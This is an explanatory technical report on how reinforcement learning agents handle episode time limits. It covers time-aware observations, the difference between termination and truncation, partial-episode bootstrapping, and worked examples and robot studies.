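# How reinforcement learning agents keep track of elapsed time and the end of an episode

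## Episodes, time limits and why a hidden limit breaks the Markov property

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Training usually runs in episodes. An episode is one run of the agent in its environment, from a reset to an end. Researchers mostly set a time limit, a fixed number of steps after which the software stops the run and starts another. The limit is typically 1,000 steps on the simulated robots that researchers commonly use to compare their methods.

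The cap on episode length changes the problem because the best action may depend on how many steps remain, and the agent's input normally contains no clock. This raises the questions of whether an agent can tell where it is in an episode, how it could do so without being given the time, and what it does with that information. The same questions arise for language-model agents, whose limits are set in tokens, turns or seconds.

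### Returns, values and bootstrapping

Murphy's (2024) overview *Reinforcement Learning* describes the basic loop. At every moment the environment is in some state, which is a full description of its situation. The agent receives an observation, which may show all or only part of the state, and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, which may include some randomness. For example, in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the observation contains joint angles and speeds, the actions are torques, and the agent earns reward for moving forward without falling over.

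Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with distant rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 fifteen steps away is worth about 0.86 now. Discounting keeps the endless sum finite. Murphy notes that an agent that discounts by $\gamma$ also acts as though the whole interaction had a probability of $1-\gamma$ of stopping at each step.

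If the episode must stop at step $T$, the sum stops too. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the time-limited return as

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T .$$

This sum has only $T-t$ terms, so it stays finite even with $\gamma = 1$, that is, with no discounting at all.

A value function assigns to each state the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. Monte Carlo methods learn these values by waiting until the episode ends and averaging the returns that followed each state. Bootstrapping methods update their estimates during the episode. After a single step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, they move the estimate for $s$ towards the target $r + \gamma \hat v(s')$, where $\hat v(s')$ is the current estimate for the next state. If the step ends the episode, no reward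 can follow, so the target is $r$ alone.

### The Markov property and the missing clock

An environment has the Markov property when the current state and action determine the probabilities of everything that follows, so the earlier history adds no information. Whether the property holds depends on what the state includes. For a ball in flight, the state must include velocity as well as position, because position alone doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling. The standard guarantees of reinforcement learning assume the Markov property.

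If every episode stops after $T$ steps and the observation omits the step count, the Markov property fails. An agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ moves to the next state and goes on collecting reward if steps remain, but collects nothing more if this was step $T$. Which of these happens depends on how many steps the agent has already taken, and $s$ and $a$ don't include that part of the history.

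Pardo and colleagues describe the time-limited environment as a stack of $T$ copies of the original, followed by a last one that leads only to the end of the episode. The stack is like a building with $T$ identical floors, where every action moves the agent around the floor plan and up one floor, and the episode ends above the top floor. The Markov property holds if the state includes the floor number. A time-aware agent has this number because it observes the elapsed or remaining time, but a time-unaware agent receives the same observation in a given room on every floor.

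Textbook theory includes the time step in its notation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a finite-horizon process, one with a predetermined number of steps, by giving each step $h$ its own transition probabilities $P_h$ and reward function $r_h$. An appendix to *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (2026), a physics paper that uses the same mathematics, points out that even when the transition probabilities and rewards never change, the best policy over a finite horizon can vary with time because of what happens at the boundary. It divides such a policy into a long phase in which elapsed time makes no difference and a final phase, close to the limit, in which it matters because little future reward remains.

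*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a proof that a classic infinite-horizon process, which has no time limit, always has an optimal policy that ignores the time. Many environments may have left the time out of the agent's observations partly because their designers had the infinite-horizon problem in mind and added the limit for convenience. Specialists in optimal control had long known that an agent needs to track time when the horizon is finite, but Pardo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning research, and the design of its popular benchmarks, had largely overlooked this.

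The agent's problem is an example of state aliasing, or perceptual aliasing, in which different situations look identical to the agent but require different actions. Chrisman's 1992 paper *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can see only forward and should back up only if there is a battery charger behind it.

*Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) shows how aliasing, in which different states look the same to the agent, disrupts learning. Its example is a corridor of eight states with a reward of 5,000 at the right-hand end, so the best policy is always to go right. The third and sixth states look the same to the agent, so the learner keeps one value for both. That value settles between the two true values, too high for the state far from the reward and too low for the state near it. Between these two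 states, the inflated value behind the agent comes to exceed the value ahead, and the learner begins to turn back. Whitehead and Ballard found that the learner moved away from the optimal policy even when it started there, and they argue that such a system will keep oscillating among policies. The aliased states in their example differ in place, while those produced by a hidden time limit differ only in time, but the shared value is averaged in the same way.

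To an agent without a clock, the end of an episode looks random. If the agent stays in the start state for an entire episode of $T$ steps, it visits that state $T$ times and the episode ends on one of those visits, so the apparent probability that the state ends the episode is $1/T$. If it always leaves at once and never returns, the apparent probability is zero. Other policies can give values in between. For example, if the agent leaves for good with probability 1/2 at each step of a three-step episode, then on average one in seven visits to the start state ends the episode. The time limit is fixed in every case, but the ending probability that the agent would estimate depends on its own policy.

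This is a problem for a learning agent because its policy keeps changing. In an ordinary Markov environment, Q-learning, a standard bootstrapping method that estimates a value for each action in each state, reaches the same answer whatever policy the agent follows, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) showed that when some of the state is hidden, the values Q-learning reaches depend on the policy the agent followed during learning. Fixed time limits are not the only ending rule with this defect. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022), episodes become more likely to end as the costs of the agent's past behaviour accumulate, so the chance of ending also depends on the whole history.

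### The Last Moment problem

Pardo and colleagues devised a problem with two states, A and B, to isolate the role of time. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to B for a reward of 1. Once in B, it cannot leave, and it receives a reward of −1 for every step it spends there. The episode ends after $T$ steps.

If the agent can observe how much time is left, we can solve the problem backwards from the end. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe the general scheme in their 1996 survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*. With $h$ steps left, the agent takes the best action for $h$ steps, then the best action for $h-1$, and so on down to one. For $T = 3$ and no discounting, the calculation from state A is as follows.

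| Steps left | Return from staying | Return from jumping | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | jump |
| 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | stay |
| 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | stay |

With one step left, the agent can jump without penalty because the episode ends before it spends a step in the trap. With two steps left, jumping immediately gives a reward of 1 and then a penalty of 1, so it is better to stay and jump on the last step. With three left, an immediate jump leads to two penalized steps in the trap. The best policy is to stay twice and jump on the last step, for a return of 1. Mild discounting does not change this policy. At $\gamma = 0.99$ with two steps left, staying is worth 0.99 and jumping 0.01.

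Now remove the clock and any memory. In state A the agent always receives the same observation, so all it can do is jump with some fixed probability $p$ at every step. A jump on the first, second or third step returns −1, 0 or 1, and the agent reaches these jumps with probabilities $p$, $(1-p)p$ and $(1-p)^2p$. The expected return is

$$-p + (1-p)^2 p = -p^2(2-p).$$

That is negative for every $p$ above zero, so the best a memoryless agent can do at $T = 3$ is never jump and earn nothing.

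At $T = 2$, a jump on the first step returns 0 and a jump on the second returns 1, so an agent that jumps with probability $p$ at each step has an expected return of $p(1-p)$. This peaks at 0.25 when $p = 1/2$, well below the 1 that a time-aware agent earns. It is still better than staying in place, which Pardo and colleagues describe as the best feasible policy without a clock for any $T$ above 1. At $T = 2$, their claim holds only among policies that always take the same action.

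Singh and colleagues had found the same ordering in a problem that never ends. Their agent moves between two states that look alike. The action that earns a reward of 1 in one state earns −1 in the other, and the agent changes state after each success, so it must alternate actions to keep succeeding. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that always takes the same action returns at best −8, because it succeeds on the first step and fails on every later one. An agent that chooses by coin flip returns 0 on average. One that strictly alternates returns at least 8, even if its first action is wrong, compared with 10 for an agent that can tell the states apart. Acting randomly recovers part of the return lost to aliasing, and a policy that changes with time recovers more, but Singh and colleagues point out that such a policy requires a memory of the time elapsed.

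### The Two-Goal gridworld

No useful memoryless policy exists for the Last Moment problem at $T=3$. A second problem from Pardo and colleagues shows a less obvious failure, where a good memoryless policy exists but the confusion during training keeps the learner from finding it.

The environment is a grid of cells. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the top-right corner, 20 for reaching the bottom-left corner, -1 for each move and 0 for staying put. Each episode begins in a random cell and ends when the agent reaches a goal or after three steps. The sensible policy is to walk to a goal if one is within three steps and otherwise to stand still. This policy doesn't require the agent to track time, because an agent that starts within three steps of a goal and heads straight for it always has enough time to reach it.

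Pardo and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning in its simplest form, a table of values, using random actions and $\gamma = 0.99$. The time-aware agent had a separate table for each time step and learned the sensible policy easily. The time-unaware agent had a single table. From a cell next to the large goal, a move costs 1 and collects 50, so the value there is 49, whatever the time. From a cell farther out, the agent has one, two or three steps left, about equally often. In two cases out of three the episode continues after the move and the update includes the value of the next cell; in the remaining third the limit strikes and the update records only the cost of the move. The learned value of a cell therefore settles at

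$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(-1 + \gamma\, v(s')\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = -1 + 0.66\, v(s'),$$

where $s'$ is the best neighbouring cell. Starting from 49 and applying the formula again and again gives the second column of the table below. The other columns show what the agent could really obtain from each distance, given the steps left. The table leaves the smaller goal out of account.

| Steps to the goal | Learned value | Attainable, 3 steps left | Attainable, 2 steps left | Attainable, 1 step left |
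|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cell in the last row is four steps from the goal. No episode lasts that long, so the agent can never reach the goal from there, and the cell's true value is zero at every time step. The learner still estimates it at 12. Each update uses the estimated value of the next cell, which comes from visits in other episodes that had more time left. Over many updates, value spreads back across more steps than any episode contains. Pardo and colleagues describe this as values leaking to out-of-reach states.

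The leak changes the agent's behaviour. By the same reasoning, standing still in the four-step cell has a learned value of 0.66 × 12.0, or about 7.9, which is less than 12, so the agent sets off. It makes three moves, for a total discounted penalty of 2.97, and is one cell short of the prize when the episode ends. In the experiment, the time-unaware agent always tried for the closest goal, even when it had no chance of reaching it.

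Bootstrapping causes this error. A Monte Carlo learner avoids it because it learns from complete returns, and no complete return from the four-step cell includes the 50. But Pardo and colleagues add that Monte Carlo learning does not solve every problem caused by a hidden limit. It does not help in the Last Moment problem, where the agent lacks the information it needs when it chooses an action.

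Both problems are tiny and were designed to make time-unaware agents fail. On larger tasks these agents often do reasonably well, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, as in Atari games capped at five minutes. The agent may rarely pass through the same state at different times. The observation may include something that tracks time, such as the distance covered. Discounting may also reduce the conflict.

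Discounting reduces the effect of a distant time limit. If every reward is at most $r_{\max}$, a cut-off $k$ steps ahead removes at most $\gamma^k r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ from the return. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a geometric-series bound of this kind to estimate the error from artificial step limits. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, an endless return can reach 100. A limit 1,000 steps away can reduce this by 0.004, a limit 100 steps away by 37, and a limit 10 steps away by 90. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the hidden limit therefore hardly changes the true values in the first half and mainly affects those in the last few hundred steps. With $\gamma = 1$, the effect of the limit is not discounted at any step.

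### Limits that belong to the task and limits that exist for training

So far the limit has been part of the problem, because the agent would never have more than three steps. But many limits are used only for training. Researchers often want a robot that can walk indefinitely, and they cut its training into short episodes only because frequent resets expose it to more varied situations. Pardo and colleagues separate the two cases, and the right behaviour can differ completely between them.

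If the Last Moment problem continues after the cut-off, the agent should never jump, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ the jump earns 1 and then incurs 99 in discounted penalties. An agent that learned to jump on the last step of its training episodes would have learned the wrong behaviour. In the gridworld without a limit, the agent should head for the goal worth 50 however far away it is. The mazes, rewards and training episodes are the same as before, and only the purpose of the limit has changed.

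The choice of horizon is thus part of what defines the task. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a small environment in which the agent makes a single choice among three paths. If only the next five steps count, the paths yield 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. Over an endless future with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, they yield 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. If only the long-run average matters, the third is best, with 11 per step.

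*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the paper on a widely used library that connects agents to environments, distinguishes two kinds of ending, termination and truncation. Termination is an end that belongs to the task, such as success or a fall, after which no further reward is possible. Truncation is an end imposed from outside the task, after which reward could have continued. The paper's example is a race of a set number of laps. If the finish terminates the episode, the agent should drive for exactly that many laps, and it does not matter if its line would take it into the wall just after the finish. If the finish truncates the episode, the agent should drive as if the race continued, which is slower over the set laps but much safer.

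The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a page of the library's documentation, counts a time limit as termination if it is inherent to the task and as truncation if it is not. When the limit is inherent to the task, the agent's observation must include the remaining time for the Markov property to hold. By the same reasoning, any other stop imposed from outside the task is also a truncation, such as someone halting a robot that has strayed out of bounds. This distinction is better than the paper's, which describes termination as depending on the state and truncation as depending on time, and so might suggest that every time limit is a truncation.

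The designer has to decide whether a time limit belongs to the task or exists only for training, because the simulator doesn't settle it. Pardo and colleagues used Hopper both ways, as a robot that should get as far as possible in a fixed time and as one that should hop on indefinitely. For years the common tools obscured this choice. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, reported the end of an episode through a single signal, "done", whatever the cause, and by default its standard robot tasks had a step limit but didn't tell the agent the time. This setup suits neither kind of limit. It treats the cut-off as a real end, which is right only for a limit that belongs to the task, and in that case the agent also needs to know the remaining time. The remedy for a limit that belongs to the task is to add time to the agent's input, while a limit that exists only for training requires a correction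 to the value update.

### Three senses of "awareness"

Pardo and colleagues call an agent time-aware when its input includes the remaining time. In ordinary speech, "time-aware" could have at least two other meanings, and an agent may fit one meaning but not another.

In the experiments with neural networks, the time input was one extra number added to the observation, scaled to run from −1 to 1. Such an input does not necessarily affect the agent's behaviour. In the Two-Goal gridworld, the best policy is the same at every time step, so once training is over, an agent can act perfectly without using the time input.

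Internal timekeeping means tracking time without a time input, through memory or the agent's own actions. Pardo and colleagues observe that if the time limit never varies, an agent needs only the elapsed time, which it could measure itself from the start of the episode. A network with memory might count the steps. Even without memory, a robot that runs at a steady pace can roughly estimate the elapsed time from the distance it has covered. If the limit varies between episodes, though, the agent can't work out the remaining time even from a perfect count of elapsed steps.

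End-dependent behaviour is a change in what the agent does because the end is near or because the agent can cause it. For example, the time-aware Hopper, trained on episodes of 300 steps, learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain a last bit of distance, a "photo finish" that would leave it on the ground if the simulation continued. The researchers knew the timing came from the time input they had given the agent. If an agent without that input had made the same leap, the timing might have come from memory, distance covered, or some other regularity in the run.

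Whether an agent's behaviour shows that it has information about time therefore depends on the task. In the Last Moment problem with $T = 3$, every memoryless policy earns zero or less on average, so an agent that reliably earns more must have some information about time, even if its designers left time out of its observation. A perfect score in the Two-Goal gridworld does not show this, because an agent can achieve it without any information about time.

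## Giving the agent the remaining time

When the time limit belongs to the task, the agent needs the number of steps left as part of its observation. Its value function then has two inputs, the state and the remaining time. Pardo and colleagues write it as

$$v_\pi(s,\,T-t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_{t:T} \mid S_t = s\,\right],$$

the average return that policy $\pi$ collects from state $s$ over the remaining $T-t$ steps. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, a bootstrapping learner moves this estimate towards the target

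$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ends} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first line applies to every kind of ending, including the time limit, because no reward counts after the episode ends. A time-unaware learner has one estimate per state and updates it with either line, depending on whether the episode has just reached the limit. With the remaining time as an input, the limit ends the episode only when the input shows one step left, so it no longer interferes with the estimates for two or more steps left.

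Giving the agent the remaining time also stops the leak in the Two-Goal gridworld. A value estimate with three steps left depends only on estimates with two steps left, which depend only on estimates with one step left. The value of the goal moves back one cell for each remaining step, so in a three-step episode it can't reach a cell four moves away.

### From backward induction to a clock in the input

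The idea is much older than deep reinforcement learning. The backward calculation for the Last Moment problem is an example of finite-horizon dynamic programming, which requires the designer to know the transition probabilities and rewards in advance.

Harada (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Time*, studied finite-horizon problems for agents that learn by trial and error. One can always add time to the state and run an ordinary infinite-horizon algorithm on the enlarged problem. Harada argued that this is inefficient because the algorithm does not use what the designer knows about the structure of the environment.

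The designer knows that the clock falls by one at every step, whatever the agent does. If the rest of the environment works the same way at all times, a move made with 700 steps left also shows what that move would do with 30 steps left. A learner could use that one experience to update its values for every remaining time. An algorithm that treats the two situations as unrelated states has to learn the same thing twice. Harada also used the explicit clock to model actions that take a random amount of time.

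Pardo and colleagues credit Harada with first demonstrating the importance of time in reinforcement learning. Their method is close to the one Harada called inefficient, since they add time to the observation and leave the algorithm unchanged. They chose it to allow for rewards and transitions that change with time, which means one experience can't be used to update many time steps. Using a neural network also makes the method less wasteful than it would be with tables, because an update made with 700 steps left also shifts the estimates for 699 and 701.

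### Encoding the clock

A separate table of values for each time step, as in the gridworld experiment, is exact and works well when the limit is three steps. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the agent would need 1,000 tables and would learn each one from about a thousandth of its experience.

Pardo and colleagues gave their neural networks the remaining time as the single extra number described in the first section, scaled from −1 to 1. In a 1,000-step episode, this number changes by only 0.002 per step. That is enough for behaviour that shifts gradually as time runs out. An action that is right only on the last step, as in the Last Moment problem, is probably harder to learn because the network has to respond sharply to a tiny difference in its input.

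The designer also has to choose between elapsed and remaining time, which are interchangeable only if the limit never varies. Gymnasium's *Observation Wrappers* documents an add-on that gives the agent the number of steps taken, either as a count or scaled from 0 to 1. One line of the documentation calls the count "remaining timesteps", but the examples count up. The equivalent in SB3-Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.common.wrappers.time_feature* counts down from 1 to 0 because, according to a comment in the code, "Remaining time is more general".

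Scaling the remaining time can undo that advantage. The SB3-Contrib code divides by the maximum episode length, so a value of 0.5 means 50 steps left if the limit is 100 and 500 steps left if it is 1,000. An agent that trains under several limits needs either a common scale or the limit as a second input.

An agent trained with a single time limit learns little about other limits, even if it is given a perfect countdown. If the limit is always 1,000 steps, for example, the agent sees "1,000 steps left" only in starting positions and "10 steps left" only in situations it has reached by step 990. Varying the limit during training gives it a wider range of combinations, such as a starting position with 10 steps left. Pardo and colleagues note that their approach extends to varying limits, but their benchmark experiments used a fixed limit for each task.

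Elapsed time is sometimes the natural input because the rewards follow a schedule. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) concerns formal requirements about what a system must do and when. The reward depends on the current time, so the policy and the value function take that time as an input, even though the physics does not change.

### Nineteen control tasks

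Pardo and colleagues tested the time input on 19 control tasks from OpenAI Gym, simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine. The limit was 1,000 steps on every task except Reacher, where it was 50. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps and uses value estimates to judge its actions, to train one version of the agent with the remaining time as an input and one without it. Both versions treated the time limit as a real end. The researchers ran each version with the same 10 random seeds at both $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 1$.

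The time-aware version did better on multiple tasks, but not all. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the two versions often improved together at first before the time-unaware agent levelled off, as on the Walker2d and Humanoid walking tasks. Pardo and colleagues explain that early in training, an agent falls over long before step 1,000 and hardly ever reaches the time limit. As it gets better at staying upright, it reaches the limit more often, and situations that look alike start to yield different returns. At $\gamma = 1$ the gap was larger, and the time-unaware agent often diverged drastically.

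The cause is clearest in the value estimates on InvertedPendulum, a pole-balancing task. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so we can calculate the true values for an agent that never drops it.

| Steps left | True value, $\gamma = 0.99$ | True value, $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.0 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 500 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
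| Average over the episode | 90.1 | 500.5 |

The time-aware agent quickly learned the right curve, an exponential decay at $\gamma = 0.99$ and a straight line at $\gamma = 1$. A balanced pole looks the same at step 10 and step 990, so the time-unaware agent could learn only a constant, and it learned that slowly.

The harm done by a constant estimate depends on the discount factor. Suppose the agent settles on the averages in the last row. At $\gamma = 0.99$, its estimate is within 10 of the true value except in the last 160 steps. At $\gamma = 1$, it is off by more than 100 for four-fifths of the episode. On the last step at $\gamma = 1$, the agent predicts 500 but receives 1 and the episode ends, so a one-step update treats a good action as a loss of 499. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the apparent loss is 89. A time-aware agent has no apparent loss at either discount factor, because it predicts the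 1 it receives.

This helps explain why many researchers left the remaining time out of the agent's input for years without noticing a problem. At the usual discount factor, the error is small for most of the episode, and on hard tasks the agent may seldom survive until the time limit. Cues such as the distance covered, or a network with memory, can partly make up for the missing input, but Pardo and colleagues prefer to include the time explicitly because it is simpler and makes it easier to diagnose what the agent has learned.

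The agents differed in behavior as well as in how stably they learned. On Hopper, the time-aware agent learned to leap at the end of the episode, while the time-unaware agent at $\gamma = 1$ sometimes learned to stay in place and collect the small reward for remaining upright.

### Taking more risk as time runs out

Pardo and colleagues designed another problem, Queue of Cars, to show an agent adapting to the time it has left. The agent drives a car in a slow queue, nine slots from an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8, but has a 0.1 chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

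We can again work backwards from the end. The table gives the chance of reaching the exit after each choice, without discounting. We assume the agent makes the best choices afterwards and stays in place whenever it neither advances nor crashes.

| Slots to the exit | Steps left | Overtake now | Stay in the queue now | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | overtake |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | stay |
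| 2 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.40 | overtake |
| 2 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 | overtake |
| 2 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.87 | stay |

An agent one slot from the exit with two steps left should wait, because it can still overtake on the last step if the queue doesn't move. With one step left, it should risk overtaking immediately, because it won't get another chance. An agent that sees only its position can't tell these cases apart, so it has to use the same mixture of safe and dangerous actions in both.

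The time-aware PPO agent learned to adjust its risk to both the distance and the remaining time. Standard PPO learned different suboptimal strategies depending on the random seed.

### Robots with deadlines

Engineers commonly tell a legged robot how fast to walk at each moment. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) instead gave the robot a target position and a deadline, and judged success only at the end of the episode, so the robot could choose its own path and gait. They report that it learned the new behaviours only because the reward depended on time.

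In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), one policy chooses where a four-legged robot should go and how long it may take, and other policies carry out the movement. When the researchers fixed the time instead, performance fell on longer courses, where the robot has to hurry over easy obstacles and slow down at risky ones.

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Agility*, trained a four-legged robot to catch a ball in a basket. The ball's flight sets the deadline. Cameras track the throw, a filter predicts where and when the ball will land, and the robot's 46-number observation includes the normalized time until impact. Part of the reward for being in the right place counts only when the landing is near. For flights of 0.8 to 1.2 seconds and landing spots within two metres, the robot caught more balls than a robot that followed speed commands. The two designs also differ in other ways, so the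 result doesn't show how much the time input contributed.

*Time as a Control Dimension in Robot Learning* (Jia and Chen, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of giving an agent the remaining time. Its robot arm receives the remaining time and a ratio that sets how fast its internal countdown runs. At a ratio of 1, the arm has only the shortest feasible time for the task, and at 0.5 it has twice as long. The ratio varied between 0.2 and 1 in training. Jia and Chen also rewarded the arm for finishing on schedule and limited how violently it could move objects, with a stricter limit when it had more time.

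On the shortest schedule, the real arm placed a cube in a box in 3.25 seconds on average, compared with 6.24 seconds for a policy without a clock. It saved time by sliding the cube while grasping it, then half throwing it into the box. With double the time, the arm moved more carefully. It stacked one cube on another in nine out of ten trials, compared with one for the policy without a clock. In a third test, the arm had to hand an object to a vehicle that arrived after 5 to 10 seconds. It succeeded in all ten trials, compared with two for the policy without a clock.

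The time input alone produced little of this. In simulation, Jia and Chen trained a version that received both time signals but had no reward for punctuality and no limit on rough handling. It behaved much the same whatever schedule they gave it, and often stood idle before acting. Adding the punctuality reward helped, and the handling limit helped further. The agent needs the time signals to adapt to a schedule, but training gives it little incentive to use them unless the reward depends on timing.

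*Temporal Self-Imitation Learning* (Jia and Chen, 2026), a later study, found more benefit from the input itself. One of its baselines received the elapsed time and a fixed target equal to the episode's time limit. Across 15 grid-based game tasks and 15 robot manipulation tasks, each with three random seeds, this baseline succeeded more often in training than plain PPO, but it did not consistently learn to finish quickly. Replacing the fixed target with the fastest success so far and rewarding the agent for matching it produced larger gains. The two studies are compatible, because the first measured how well a trained policy adapted to different schedules and changed conditions, while the second measured how well agents learned the tasks.

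### Running past the limit

A time-aware policy learns to do well up to the time limit, and nothing that happens afterwards affects its training. The Hopper's final leap, for example, is the right move when the period is fixed, but it is no use to a robot that should keep moving.

The time input also causes problems when a run continues past the training limit. Elapsed time rises above every value used in training, or remaining time drops below zero, and training doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave sensibly with such inputs. A designer could freeze the clock at its starting value so that the end always appears far away, but an agent trained under a single limit has received that value only at the start of an episode.

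An agent that is given the time can also learn to ignore everything else. Pardo and colleagues observe that if every episode starts in the same state and nothing is random, an optimal policy can choose its actions from the time alone. Such a policy is easier to learn, but it replays a memorized sequence and can't correct for a push. SB3-Contrib includes a test mode that holds the time input constant to check whether the agent still performs well. The code's description gives the constant as zero, but the code sets it to 1, the value at the start of an episode. This affects how to interpret the result, since zero would mean that time is up.

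Varied training makes this kind of memorization less useful. Jia and Chen randomized the task between episodes and tested the arm on the handover by pushing the box as the gripper approached. The policy with a clock recovered in seven of ten trials, re-grasping the box and then speeding up to meet the deadline, while the policy without a clock failed every time.

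## Training past a cut-off that is not part of the task

When a time limit exists only for training, the solution is to change how the learner updates its values at the cut-off. Giving the agent a clock would be a mistake, because it would learn to exploit a last step that the real task doesn't have.

### Partial-episode bootstrapping

The return from any state splits into two parts at the cut-off. Following Pardo and colleagues, the value of a state is therefore the sum of two averages:

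$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_{t:T} \mid S_t = s\,\right] + \gamma^{T-t}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,v_\pi(S_T) \mid S_t = s\,\right].$$

The first term is the reward the agent collects before the episode stops. The second is the value of $S_T$, the state in which it stops, discounted by the number of steps it takes to get there. Suppose an agent balances a pole for a reward of 1 per step, never drops it, and discounts by $\gamma = 0.99$. Every state is then worth 100. With 50 steps left, the discounted reward before the cut-off is 39.5 and the discounted value of the state at the cut-off is 60.5, so a learner that leaves out the second term underestimates the value by more than half.

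The agent never sees the rewards that would have followed the cut-off, but it already has an estimate of them in $\hat v(S_T)$. Partial-episode bootstrapping means using that estimate. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a truncation.} \end{cases}$$

The time-aware target in the previous section used $r$ alone at every kind of ending. Here the target uses $r$ alone only when the ending is part of the task, and the value estimate does not take time as an input.

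With this change, Q-learning in the Two-Goal gridworld learned to go to the goal worth 50 from every cell, which is the best policy when there is no time limit. Under that policy, the cell four steps from the goal is worth 44.6. Without the change, the learner estimated its value at 12.0, which is too low when there is no limit, although it is too high for a three-step episode.

PPO needs a slightly different correction. It judges each action by its advantage, meaning how much better things turned out than the value estimate predicted, and it usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE). This method adds up the one-step prediction errors that follow an action, giving later errors less weight. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library of GPU code for such calculations, uses separate flags for the two kinds of ending. In this report's notation, the formulas are

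$$\delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,(1-d_t^{\text{term}})\,\hat v(S_{t+1}) - \hat v(S_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,(1-d_t)\,A_{t+1}.$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the one-step error, $A_t$ is the advantage, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far back errors carry. The flag $d_t^{\text{term}}$ is 1 if the step ended in a termination, and $d_t$ is 1 if the episode ended for any reason. A termination removes the next state's value and stops the sum. A truncation keeps the next state's value but also stops the sum, because the steps stored next belong to another episode.

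On the pole-balancing agent's last step before the cut-off, the correct error is 1 + 99 − 100 = 0. If the learner treats the truncation as a termination, the error is 1 − 100 = −99. With $\lambda = 0.95$, this false penalty shrinks by about 6% with each step back in time. The action ten steps earlier still receives a penalty of 54, and the one fifty steps earlier a penalty of 5, although the agent did nothing wrong on any of these steps.

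Pardo and colleagues also suggest using the method in training schemes that start the agent near the goal and gradually move the starting point away. As soon as the agent enters a state whose value it has already learned well, the program can stop the episode and bootstrap from that state's value.

### How large the error is

The pole-balancing example also gives the size of the error when a learner treats every truncation as a termination. All states look alike and the agent never fails, so one visit in $T$ is the last of its episode. On that visit the target is 1, and on all the others it is $1 + \gamma v$. The estimate settles where

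$$v = 1 + \gamma\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{T}\right)v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{1}{1-\gamma\,(1-1/T)} .$$

The table gives the result for $\gamma = 0.99$ and the average that a Monte Carlo learner would reach from complete episodes. GAE mixes the two methods, so its result should fall between theirs.

| Time limit | One-step bootstrapping | Monte Carlo | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 100 |
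| 300 | 75.2 | 68.6 | 100 |
| 200 | 66.9 | 57.1 | 100 |
| 50 | 33.6 | 21.8 | 100 |

The formula has the same form as the value of an endless task with a smaller discount factor, $\gamma(1-1/T)$. With a limit of 50 steps, an agent that should discount by 0.99 effectively discounts by 0.97. The smaller factor matters when the agent has to give up some reward now to collect more later, but it makes no difference in pole-balancing, which involves no such trade-off.

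Dividing the learned value by the true one gives

$$\frac{v}{v_{\text{true}}} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)\,T}} .$$

A limit of 99 steps halves the value at $\gamma = 0.99$, and a limit of 999 steps halves it at $\gamma = 0.999$. Whether 1,000 steps is a long limit therefore depends on the discount factor.

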